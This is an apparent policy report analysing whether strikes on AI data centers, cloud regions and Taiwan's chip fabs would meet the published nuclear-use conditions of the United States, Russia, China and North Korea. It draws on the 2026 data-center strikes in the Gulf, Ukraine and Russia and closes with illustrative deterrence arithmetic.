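Some data centers are also used for government work. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion that covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The companies run classified work in separate facilities at undisclosed locations. Ordinary commercial sites serve many civilian agencies, hospitals and banks. The United States does not publish which systems its nuclear command relies on, though most probably use dedicated networks.

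In the five cases below, an attack is *covered* if it fits a published condition, meaning that the policy permits nuclear use. It is *open* if the wording could include it but leaves the judgment to leaders. It is *excluded* if the state has promised not to use nuclear weapons in response, or if the attack falls short of the wording on any ordinary reading. Unless stated otherwise, a nuclear-armed rival attacks the state whose policy is under discussion.

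### Case 1: a corrupted training run

An intruder could alter the data or the software during a training run so that the model comes out useless. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one, but if they notice the tampering late, they could lose months of work and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars.

This does not meet the conditions in either American text. The loss is too small to be a "significant" strategic attack under the 2018 wording or a "high consequence" one under the 2022 wording, and it is far below Robert Soofer's 2018 example of thousands of casualties in a city. Attribution would also be a problem. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) tells adversaries that the United States can identify them and hold them accountable, even for "new forms of aggression", but a subtle error in a model may look like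 an engineering mistake for months.

No Russian condition applies, since malicious code is not a conventional weapon and the damage would not disrupt Russia's nuclear forces. North Korea's law requires a "fatal military attack", and ruining a computer file would hardly qualify.

The answer could change if the corruption went unnoticed and the developer released the model. If operators used the model to run a power grid and it failed on the attacker's command, the attack would belong with the fifth case, because governments would judge it by its effect on the grid.

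### Case 2: one large campus destroyed, with few deaths

Suppose missiles or drones wreck a data center campus the size of Colossus 2 at night and kill a dozen people. Attackers hit data centers in 2026, so the means for such an attack exist.

The 2018 American wording covers attacks on "civilian population or infrastructure", and private ownership does not exclude a data center. If "civilian" applies to both nouns, a commercial data center is one of the clearest examples. American domestic security law defines critical infrastructure, regardless of ownership, as systems and assets, "physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The government counts information technology among its critical sectors. These definitions do not govern nuclear policy, but a Pentagon lawyer would find it difficult to argue that "infrastructure" meant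 only public property.

It is harder to say whether the attack is "significant" and "strategic". The country would lose about 5 percent of its AI compute and tens of billions of dollars, but it could replace the campus in a couple of years. On those facts alone, the case for a nuclear response is weak. But officials would also weigh the context, as John Rood said in 2018. A missile attack on American soil would be an act of war whatever it hit, and a president might see it as the start of a larger attack. The strike could therefore arguably qualify under the 2018 text, but only barely under the 2022 text, which covers only a "narrow range" of attacks.

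The Pentagon also stated in the 2018 review that any nuclear operations would adhere to the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm disproportionate to the military advantage. This limits how the United States could respond to a strike on data centers or chip fabs, but does not determine whether the strike counts as an extreme circumstance.

For Russia, the answer depends mostly on the weapon. One ballistic missile aimed at a data center near Moscow would meet the literal wording of the condition on ballistic missile launches, though Polish analysts doubt that Moscow reads it that way. A large swarm of drones crossing the border might meet the massive-launch condition, because the decree does not define "massive". A handful of drones that did the same damage would meet the conditions only if they posed a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial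 integrity, and the loss of one data center would not pose such a threat.

A private data center also fits poorly into Russia's clause on critical sites, which covers "state or military infrastructure". This problem does not arise in North Korea, where the state owns practically everything. The country's law does not define "important strategic objects", so Pyongyang could decide after an attack that a computing center was one.

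### Case 3: a cloud region that also serves the military

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a company runs as a unit, usually in one metropolitan area. If the military uses a region for payroll or logistics, an attack on it is only slightly more serious than the previous case. The attack is far more serious if nuclear forces rely on the region for warning data or communications.

The 2018 American text covers an attack on a data center that carries part of the American nuclear command system, because its list includes nuclear command and control. The data center could be in Europe or the Gulf, since the wording refers to American or allied nuclear forces and their command, wherever they are. The 2022 text has no such list, so it leaves the question open, but disabling the president's warning system would be among the strongest candidates for a "strategic-level" attack.

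Russia's clause on critical sites also covers a cyber or missile attack on data centers if losing them would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Russia could still call a privately owned data center military infrastructure if its armed forces ran systems there. North Korea's law names attacks on nuclear command, so it also covers attacks on data centers that support it.

China's pledge excludes a nuclear response here too, but this is where the Pentagon and other outsiders most doubt it.

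Neither the American nor the Russian wording mentions the attacker's intention, so a state that bombed a cloud region only to slow a rival's AI work could unknowingly meet a declared condition for nuclear use. This kind of entanglement is itself a danger.

### Case 4: the destruction of Taiwan's leading fabs

Destroying Taiwan's chip fabs would cause the most serious loss an attacker could inflict by striking a few industrial sites, but American declaratory policy fits this case awkwardly because the fabs are not American. The United States would consider using nuclear weapons to defend the vital interests of "allies, and partners". Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States, so it could qualify only as a partner.

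The United States has promised much less to partners than to allies. In the 2018 review, the U.S. Department of Defense described extended nuclear deterrence commitments that assure "European, Asian, and Pacific allies". At the briefing on the review, Under Secretary of State Thomas Shannon called these formal commitments to use nuclear force to protect allies "if necessary". Neither the review nor Shannon made such a commitment to partners, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 does not make one either. The act treats an attempt to decide Taiwan's future by force as a matter of "grave concern" to the United States and leaves the president and Congress to determine the response. The United States would therefore consider using nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan but has never promised to do so.

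The American texts could apply even if Taiwan is not a partner. If a strike stopped TSMC's fabs, American companies would lose the source of nearly all their leading AI chips, and a president could call the strike an attack on the vital interests of the United States itself. This argument is plausible, and the damage would last for years. But no published American text lists the supply of chips as a reason for nuclear use, and the loss would still have to amount to an "extreme circumstance". The question is open under both the 2018 and 2022 texts.

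China would most likely destroy the fabs, or cripple them by accident, during an invasion of Taiwan. An American president would then have to decide what to do about a war with China, in which the fabs would be one loss among many. Taiwan or the United States might also disable the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, could call an American strike on the fabs an attack on China, but its no-first-use pledge would still rule out a nuclear response. Russia's decree and North Korea's law do not cover factories in Taiwan.

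The word "partner" matters in the Gulf as well. Epoch lists a campus in the United Arab Emirates that the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI will use. It expects the campus to hold the equivalent of about two million H100s by the start of 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. The Emirates has no mutual-defense treaty with the United States, but the Biden administration named it a "major defense partner" in September 2024, so the word fits it more literally than it fits Taiwan. In October 2025 Trump went further for Qatar, with an executive order that treats an armed attack on its territory, sovereignty "or critical infrastructure" as a threat to American peace and security. The order lists military measures among the possible responses but does not mention nuclear weapons.

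If Iran attacked a Gulf data center, the separate Iran policy in the 2022 text would point to a non-nuclear response.

### Case 5: a campaign against many campuses and the power grid

Destroying the five largest American data center campuses would remove about a sixth of the country's AI compute. If the attack also brought down the power grid for weeks, many people would die as hospitals, water systems and heating failed. The grid damage would count far more than the lost compute toward meeting the declared conditions.

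The 2018 American text covers such a campaign, since it would do grave harm to both population and infrastructure. At the time, Air & Space Forces Magazine gave serious damage to the power grid as an example of a non-nuclear attack that might bring a nuclear launch. Using only malicious code would not exempt an attacker, because the wording depends on the attack's effects. The 2022 text lists no examples and so leaves the case open, but such a campaign fits "high consequence, strategic-level attacks" better than any of the other cases that do not involve nuclear command.

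Russia's decree covers the campaign if the attacker uses missiles or drones in large numbers. The massive-launch condition would apply, and the collapse of the national grid could pose a critical threat to sovereignty. It is unclear whether the decree covers a campaign of cyberattacks alone. Such a campaign does not fit the conventional-aggression clause, but it might cut the power to a site that Russia's nuclear forces need.

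A non-nuclear strike on data centers or chip fabs would meet the conditions for nuclear use in North Korea's law, while China's no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response. Some foreign planners would worry that the pledge might not hold in this case too, because of the passage on attacks against power stations, dams and cities in the 2004 Chinese missile-force textbook.

### The results

| Attack | US, 2018 wording | US, 2022 wording (formally in force) | Russia, 2024 | China, 2025 | North Korea, 2022 |
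|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corrupted training run | Excluded: the loss is not "significant" or "strategic" | Excluded: not "high consequence" | Excluded: no conventional weapon and no nuclear site | Excluded: no first use | Excluded: not a "fatal military attack" |
| 2. One campus, few deaths | Open: it is infrastructure, but the loss may not be significant | Open, barely: the range of attacks is "narrow" | Covered if by ballistic missile; open if by a large swarm; otherwise excluded | Excluded: no first use | Open: "strategic objects" has no definition |
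| 3. Cloud region with nuclear command functions | Covered: command and control is on the list | Open: no list, but a strong candidate | Covered if the loss would disrupt the nuclear response | Excluded, though outsiders doubt the pledge most here | Covered: the law names nuclear command |
| 4. Taiwan's leading fabs | Open: Taiwan is at most a "partner" | Open: same reason | Excluded: outside Russia and Belarus | Excluded: no first use, even for territory China claims | Excluded: not an object of its state |
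| 5. Many campuses and the grid | Covered: population and infrastructure | Open: no list, but the effect fits | Covered if by massed missiles or drones; open if by cyberattack alone | Excluded, with some doubt | Covered: a fatal attack on strategic objects |

The marks for the United States assume an attacker such as China or Russia. If the attacker is a non-nuclear member of the NPT in good standing, the US negative security assurance rules out a nuclear response in every row, although Washington could change that assurance under its 2018 reservation. Russia's assurance would not protect a country that attacked Russian data centers with American help.

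### Could losing an AI lead count as a threat to sovereignty?

Some people believe that the first country to build much more capable AI will dominate the rest. A government that believed this might regard an attack on its AI projects as a threat to its future independence, even if few people died. Putin expressed a similar view in 2017, when he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russian policy documents also use the term "technological sovereignty".

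As worded, Russia's nuclear decree does not treat falling behind in AI as grounds for nuclear use. A rival that pulled ahead through its own research would have committed no armed aggression, and an attack would itself have to create the critical threat the decree requires. Russia also has no lead in AI to lose, and the United States and China together account for more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. A Russian official could make a stronger argument if a strike on data centers also shut down the computers the government runs on, since the threat to sovereignty would then be immediate.

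The relevant phrase in US policy is "vital interests". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, so officials could easily describe the AI lead as a vital interest. They would still need an "extreme circumstance", and a single strike is unlikely to end the country's lead. If the United States has 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 and China has about 10 percent, China would have to destroy about six-sevenths of the American total to draw level. Compute is only one measure of a lead. Losing a single training run could matter more if the two countries were very close and that run was about to produce a decisive system, but nobody could be sure of this beforehand.

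China's government includes the country's development among its core interests. A strike that ended China's hopes of catching up would harm those interests, but the no-first-use pledge would still apply.

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review comes closest to the subject in a passage on technological uncertainty. It says that a breakthrough that left US nuclear forces or their command highly vulnerable would "dramatically affect" nuclear requirements, policy and posture. Advanced AI might one day be such a breakthrough. But the passage is about which forces and policies the United States would need then, and it does not make a rival's progress a reason to use nuclear weapons.

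## What has happened when thresholds were tested and data centers were struck?

No state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, although non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear-armed ones several times, and in 2026 the attackers began to hit data centers. These wars are the best available evidence of where the real nuclear thresholds lie. Most of the recent cases involve Russia, which has published detailed conditions for nuclear use and has had to decide after each attack whether to act on them.

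### Israel in 1973 and Britain in 1982

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights, land that Israel had captured in 1967. Israel probably had a small nuclear arsenal by then, but its only declared policy was a promise not to be the first to "introduce" such weapons to the region. On the second day, with Syrian tanks close to breaking through, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan reportedly asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to let officials prepare a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. The story comes from Arnan Azaryahu, a confidant of another minister, who told it to the historian Avner Cohen decades later, so the details are uncertain. Israel recovered with conventional forces and an American airlift.

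Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, on April 2, 1982. Britain had promised in 1978 not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had joined the NPT or made a similar binding commitment. Argentina had done neither, so the promise did not cover it. A British defense minister nevertheless told the House of Lords that month that there was no question of using nuclear weapons in the dispute. Some of the ships Britain sent carried nuclear depth charges, which the government admitted only in 2003. Britain retook the islands in June with conventional forces, losing six ships and 255 servicemen.

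Both governments had a fair chance of winning without nuclear weapons and were fighting over land outside their core territory, so these cases provide little evidence about an attack on a country's industry at home.

### Russia's record from 2022 to 2025

As far as outsiders know, the war in Ukraine came closest to nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. Ukrainian forces had broken through near Kharkiv and were threatening to trap about 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnipro. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if the Ukrainians surrounded those troops. Russia withdrew them that November and the alarm passed. The estimate may have been too high, but it concerned the possible loss of an army, not damage to infrastructure, and no condition in Russia's 2020 decree mentioned such a loss.

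In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia. A few days later Ukraine attacked another at Orsk, roughly 1,500 kilometers from the front, apparently without doing much harm. Such radars are obvious candidates for the decree's clause on critical sites. A Ukrainian official said the stations tracked Ukrainian weapons, but outside experts doubted this because such radars are built to detect missiles at high altitude and long range.

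American officials were worried enough to raise the attacks with Kyiv, according to the Washington Post. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator who used to run the space agency, blamed Washington and warned of nuclear catastrophe. The Russian government said little and announced no special reprisal. It held exercises with tactical nuclear weapons that week, but it had announced them on May 6, before the attacks, in response to Western talk of sending troops to Ukraine. Its restraint is easier to understand given that Ukraine has no nuclear missiles. Russian officers had no reason to think Ukraine was attacking their radars to hide a nuclear launch, a possibility they would have had to consider if the United States had damaged the same station.

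On August 6, 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into the Kursk region and took about 1,000 square kilometers within weeks, the first foreign occupation of Russian land since the Second World War. Putin called it a provocation and had the security service run a "counterterrorist operation", a label that understated the invasion. Zelensky told Ukrainian diplomats that the invasion had shown that Russia's red lines were an illusion. Russia's 2020 nuclear deterrence decree, then still in force, did not clearly allow a nuclear response.

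Kursk became a better test on November 19, when Putin signed the new decree with its lower standard while Ukraine still held several hundred square kilometers of the region. He never applied the new standard there. Russian and North Korean troops kept fighting in Kursk through the winter, and in late April 2025 Russia's top general reported that they had retaken the region.

Two days after Ukraine's ATACMS strike of November 19, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin presented the launch as a response to the use of American and British missiles. The strike was conventional, but it was also a nuclear signal of a sort, since the Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads. Moscow notified Washington shortly before the launch.

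On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks it had hidden deep inside Russia and attacked air bases from the Arctic to eastern Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and which Russia had been using to fire conventional ones at Ukraine.

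The attack directly damaged part of Russia's nuclear forces. It arguably fell under the clause on critical sites, although Russia could still have answered a nuclear attack with its land-based missiles and submarines, which carry most of its warheads. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for the war, said the risk of escalation was "going way up" because Ukraine had struck at an opponent's nuclear triad. Russian negotiators met the Ukrainians in Istanbul the day after the attack, as planned. Trump then spoke to Putin and reported that Putin had said "very strongly" that he would have to respond. On the night of June 5 Russia fired more than 400 drones and some 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this its answer to "terrorist acts". Russia had already launched similar barrages before the attack, and it launched larger ones that summer.

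### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Russia hit a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion, according to Microsoft. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, dates the first deliberate physical attack on private-sector data centers to March 2026, when Iran struck them in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against it.

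Iranian drones struck two data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings, cut the power supply and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only at two of these sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or still-accessible copies.

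The 2022 review's policy on Iran pointed to a non-nuclear response. The United States was already at war with Iran when drones hit Amazon's data centers, so its later strikes continued an existing campaign. Balents describes an American response of technology diplomacy, development finance and military investment in computing, and criticizes it as poorly coordinated. She mentions no nuclear threat and no reprisal specifically for the data center attacks. Some of the measures she lists, such as the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, predate those attacks.

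After the March strikes, Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps named dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms as targets. In mid-October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, the campus that OpenAI is due to use. The project, first planned as a ten-square-mile site, is now reportedly under review. The cost of insuring data centers in the Gulf has risen. Iran therefore imposed costs on American AI companies with weapons far cheaper than the buildings they hit, and drew no response beyond what its other actions had already provoked.

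### Russia strikes Ukrainian data centers

Russia began its campaign against Ukrainian data centers on September 23, 2026. Ukrainian officials said an attack that day cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). By October 8, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, some of them more than once (Meduza, *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers*, 2026). Ukrainian officials said they were moving equipment underground, copying data to the cloud and relocating some infrastructure abroad.

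The Russian Defense Ministry justified each attack by the target's military use, saying that the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. According to the technology site CNews, the ministry described one, New-Telco, as a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defense ministry's internet traffic, and another, United DC, as a provider of international communications to Ukraine's intelligence services. The ministry also called the campaign a "forced digital detox", which suggests that it was meant at least partly to inconvenience civilians.

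These targets were not AI laboratories, and Ukraine had no nuclear threshold for Russia to test. The campaign is relevant because it explains what Ukraine did next.

### Ukraine strikes Yandex and Sberbank

On the night of October 8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow. Russians use Yandex for search, maps, taxis, email and cloud computing. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) calls the attack the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the 2022 invasion. Nobody was hurt, but the site stopped operating entirely.

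At first it was unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at the data center, because the strike hit the grounds of the Sasta machine-tool plant, which supplies defense companies and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The data center occupies part of the plant's former premises. Two further attacks made the intention clear. Yandex announced on October 9 that drones had also hit its data center in the Kaluga region, southwest of Moscow, and "disabled" part of its infrastructure, according to Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*. On October 11, drones knocked out a third data center near Vladimir, east of Moscow.

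On the first day of the campaign, Zelensky said Ukraine was responding in kind to Russian strikes, including those on data centers, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Andriy Kovalenko, a former head of the Ukrainian government's center against disinformation, said, "Two can play that game." On this account, Ukraine hit data centers because Russia had, not to win an AI race. Politico Europe, as summarized in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, said the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications.

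The outages spread beyond Yandex. On the first day, the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at around 70 percent of normal. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* describes how problems with file storage and documents spread to email, and then to customers of Yandex's cloud, including the mobile operator MegaFon, Russian Railways and T-Bank. The websites of several regional governments also failed. Search and taxi services stayed up that day, though people later had trouble with payments and navigation.

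Yandex trained its AI models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. The most powerful, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021. *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant that Meduza republished, concludes that all three "likely" suffered serious damage from fire and smoke. The data centers cooled their equipment with outside air, so soot may have reached the electronics. Cleaning could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because sanctions prevent Russia from buying them openly.

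Other reports presented this probability as fact. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarizes the same investigation but states that the attacks shut down all three machines indefinitely. At least a temporary shutdown is very likely, because two of the sites stopped work completely. It is much less certain how much of the hardware survived, and Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told Politico that the real scale of the damage was unknown.

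On October 14, drones attacked a data center at Balakovo, in the Saratov region, belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and, with Yandex, one of its main AI developers. According to the state broadcaster Vesti, the regional governor reported one death in the city and damage to several homes. The bank said its services were running normally and no employee was hurt. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) calls the site the country's top data center in its headline. The Council on Foreign Relations says it was still under construction, which would explain why services were not disrupted. By October 23, drones had also struck a server farm of the social network VKontakte, bringing the total to five sites in five regions, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

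The sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November 10 most services were back. Yandex had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected customer data and said the remaining 3 percent was lost for good. Full repairs could take up to six months. Russia lost a larger share of its total than the United States would if it lost Colossus 2, its largest AI campus, though the comparison is loose because general data center capacity is not the same as AI compute.

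Legal experts disagreed with both governments' treatment of these sites as fair targets. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told Politico that such strikes probably violate international humanitarian law. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in that law, said a data center is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence or running military AI tools could meet that test, but hosting propaganda accounts would not.

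### What Moscow said and did

The Kremlin at first played down the damage. On October 13 its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, conceded that Yandex was having "difficulties" but called it a strong company that was taking urgent measures, according to Europa Press' *El Kremlin reconoce que el gigante informático Yandex "pasa dificultades"* (2026). Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, went further and called the attack "unprecedented". He took comfort that Yandex's services were still working and said his ministry was arranging protection for data centers with the Defense Ministry, according to the trade site ServerNews.

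On October 14 Putin held a meeting on information security. It included several people who would advise him in a nuclear crisis, among them Dmitry Medvedev, Security Council secretary Sergei Shoigu and the head of foreign intelligence. Vedomosti reported that Peskov denied the meeting was a response to the strikes and called it "much more systemic". In the public part, Putin spoke of "direct and hybrid external aggression" and of growing cyber threats to the economy and the government. The word "aggression" also appears in the nuclear decree, but Putin asked for better digital security and closer coordination with internet companies and banks, and he gave the floor first to the head of Sberbank.

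Putin acknowledged the strikes on October 15 in a video call with a business association. "They took the first step and we began to answer," he said, adding that the Ukrainians were now "squealing" about attacks on their energy supply and data centers and should have thought about the consequences beforehand (The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026)). His claim that Ukraine struck first is wrong for data centers, because Russia had been hitting Ukrainian sites for two weeks before the first confirmed Ukrainian strike. He may have meant the wider exchange of strikes on economic targets. In August, after Ukrainian drones hit warehouses of the online retailer Ozon, he had accused Kyiv of opening Pandora's box, and Peskov had said that Russia's responses "are felt in Kyiv every day, every night" (Meduza's *Kremlin on Ukrainian strikes on Ozon warehouses*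 (2026)).

Putin was therefore threatening more of what Russia was already doing. Commentators in the Russian press expected the same. Yuri Knutov, a military expert, told Izvestia that Russia might strike energy sites and Ukrainian computing centers with civilian and military uses. Another commentator, Andrei Kolesnik, promised a "harsh and massive" answer to the attack on Sberbank.

No senior Russian official appears to have cited the 2024 nuclear decree in response to the attacks on data centers. The Foreign Ministry's main nuclear warning that autumn was about a blockade of Kaliningrad and came before the strike on Sasovo. Medvedev's late-November article came closest, but of the conditions he listed, only the massive-launch clause could cover the October strikes.

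Russia's practical measures were defensive. Shadaev told members of parliament that more than 80 percent of the country's data center resources were around Moscow and that the government wanted to encourage construction in the Urals and eastern Siberia. Experts consulted by Ведомости called for backups in more places, underground sites, and protective structures like those around oil and gas plants. In early November Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity for Russian information systems and to hand it over within a day if needed, according to RBC's *Путин обязал частные дата-центры резервировать 10% мощностей*. The order would make another strike easier to recover from, whether or not the earlier strikes prompted it.

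Meanwhile Russia kept attacking Ukrainian data centers. Kommersant reported the Defense Ministry's claim that drones had hit the server rooms of the company MKM Telecom on November 22. The ministry then claimed a strike on the night of December 2 on a data center in Dnipro, which it said had supplied Ukrainian forces with communications and fast internet for processing satellite images. The next day, according to the military television channel Zvezda, it claimed strikes on another data center at Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, and on a large electricity substation. All three claims come from the attacker, and CNews notes that the extent of the damage in Dnipro was unknown. The claims still show that by December Russia regarded data centers as routine targets, listing them in the same bulletins as substations and warehouses.

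### How far the evidence goes

Taken literally, Russia's published conditions have come into play repeatedly since 2024.

| Attack on Russia | Nearest condition in force | Did the attack meet it? | Russia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armavir radar, May 2024 | Critical sites | Probably | No announced reprisal |
| Occupation of part of Kursk, after November 2024 | Critical threat to territorial integrity | Arguably | Conventional counterattack |
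| American ballistic missiles, November 2024 | Launch of ballistic missiles | Yes | Oreshnik missile without a nuclear warhead |
| Bomber bases, June 2025 | Critical sites | Arguably | Large drone and missile barrage |
| Yandex, October 2026 | Massive launch across the border | Arguably | Continued strikes on data centers and energy |

The entry for Yandex relies on the Russian Defense Ministry's own count of 399 Ukrainian drones intercepted over 18 regions and annexed Crimea on the night of the Sasovo strike. Sending that many drones across the border is "massive" in any ordinary sense. If Moscow had read the clause as broadly as Dmitri Trenin does, it could have claimed grounds for a nuclear response that night and on many others. Its conduct fits the Polish analysts' narrower reading.

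The October strikes are good evidence that a country can lose a tenth of its data center capacity, and probably the use of its best AI machines, without its leaders treating the loss as a nuclear matter. Putin spoke of retaliation in the same terms he had used about strikes on warehouses, and the leaders' reaction was so ordinary that the nuclear threshold cannot have been close.

That conclusion does not easily apply to the United States or China, because Russia had no lead in AI to lose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russia was as much as three to five years behind both countries. The Council expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020. A government that believed a training run would decide its future security would care far more about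 losing it than Putin cared about Yandex's losses.

Russia was also already at war. It had been exchanging deep strikes with Ukraine for years and had drones, missiles and target lists ready for an immediate conventional reply. A peacetime strike on an American or Chinese data center campus would start a war, and leaders would have to guess what was coming next. The Gulf case has the same weakness as evidence, since the United States was already bombing Iran when Iran hit Amazon's data centers.

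It is harder to say whether a state would be more or less likely to use nuclear weapons if its attacker also had them. Russia did not use one against Ukraine even though Kyiv could not have responded in kind, which makes its restraint more impressive. Unlike Russia, a state attacked by a nuclear rival would have to fear nuclear retaliation, a strong reason to hold back. But it would also have a reason for alarm that Russia lacked, because it could not rule out that the rival was preparing a larger strike, perhaps on its nuclear forces.

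The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best recent example of two nuclear-armed states bombing each other. On May 10 India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use, but the defense minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon. Pakistan had raised the possibility of nuclear use, at least as a signal, after four days of limited strikes on military targets, while Russia did not do so over Yandex after more than four years of war. One crisis is weak evidence, but it suggests that who attacks matters at least as much as the value of the target.

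The five attacks in the table also provide less independent evidence than their number implies, because they all tested the same leader in the same war, against an enemy he expected to defeat by conventional means. His restraint over the radars in 2024 makes his restraint over Yandex in 2026 less surprising, and neither shows how Xi Jinping or an American president would act. The attacks were also small. Drones with small warheads started fires in commercial buildings, and the one reported death was in a city near one of the targets. Nobody has yet destroyed a frontier training campus or a leading chip fab.

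## Would a nuclear threat over data centers be credible?

Russia's leaders did not respond to the loss of several large data centers in 2026 with nuclear threats. A government with more to lose might want to make such a threat in advance, and a potential attacker would have to decide whether to believe it. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, gives the standard reasoning that deterrence succeeds if the harm from the threatened punishment, multiplied by the attacker's estimate of its probability, exceeds the attacker's expected gain. Sagan was writing about chemical and biological weapons, but the formula applies to any attack.

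Suppose that destroying a rival's campus is worth 8 units to an attacker. A nuclear reply that would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm deters it if the attacker thinks the chance of that reply is above 0.8 percent, while a conventional reply that would do 20 units of harm requires a chance above 40 percent. So a nuclear threat can deter even when the attacker thinks it is very unlikely to be carried out, but a conventional threat has to be fairly believable. Much of the argument over nuclear threats is about whether that small chance of a nuclear reply is worth having and what a government gives up to get it.

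According to Sagan, an attacker's estimate of whether the defender would carry out a nuclear threat depends on five things: how much the defender has at stake, what retaliation the defender would invite, the leader's general reputation, how legitimate the response would look abroad, and how much the leader's reputation would suffer if the threat proved empty. An attacker can judge all but the last of these before a crisis begins. Sagan thinks a leader's threats barely change those judgments, because everyone knows that leaders in a confrontation have reason to exaggerate.

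A nuclear threat over a single data center is less credible because the stakes are low and the defender has other ways to respond. The largest American campus holds about 5 percent of the country's AI compute, and its owner could rebuild it in roughly two years. A foreign intelligence service can work this out, as Epoch AI did. The defender could also retaliate in kind, since data centers are big, unhardened buildings that depend on outside power and cooling. Ukraine shut several down with drones. A state that can do this to its attacker has no military need for a nuclear weapon, and the attacker knows this.

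Elbridge Colby argues that leaders would refuse options out of all proportion to the stakes, and his argument is especially relevant to nuclear threats over data centers. The kind of limited option he favors, such as a low-yield weapon fired at a remote military site, might kill few civilians, and a threat to use it would be easier to believe than a threat against a city. But using it would still invite nuclear retaliation from an attacker such as China or Russia.

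### A worked comparison

No response can restore a destroyed data center campus, so the defender has to compare the likely consequences of each option. The following numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real case.

In this example, one unit is the loss of one large data center campus, or roughly $50 billion. Nuclear retaliation against the defender's cities counts as 1,000 units, a crude figure for a loss that can't be measured in dollars. After a conventional reply, the assumed chance is 50 percent that the attacker does further harm and 1 percent that the war turns nuclear anyway. A nuclear reply cuts the chance of further harm to 10 percent but carries a 30 percent chance of nuclear retaliation.

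| What the defender still stands to lose | Expected cost of a conventional reply | Expected cost of a nuclear reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more campuses (10 units) | 0.5 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 301 |
| Its survival (1,000 units) | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 510 | 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 400 |
| Its survival, if conventional weapons work as well as nuclear ones | 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 110 | 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 400 |

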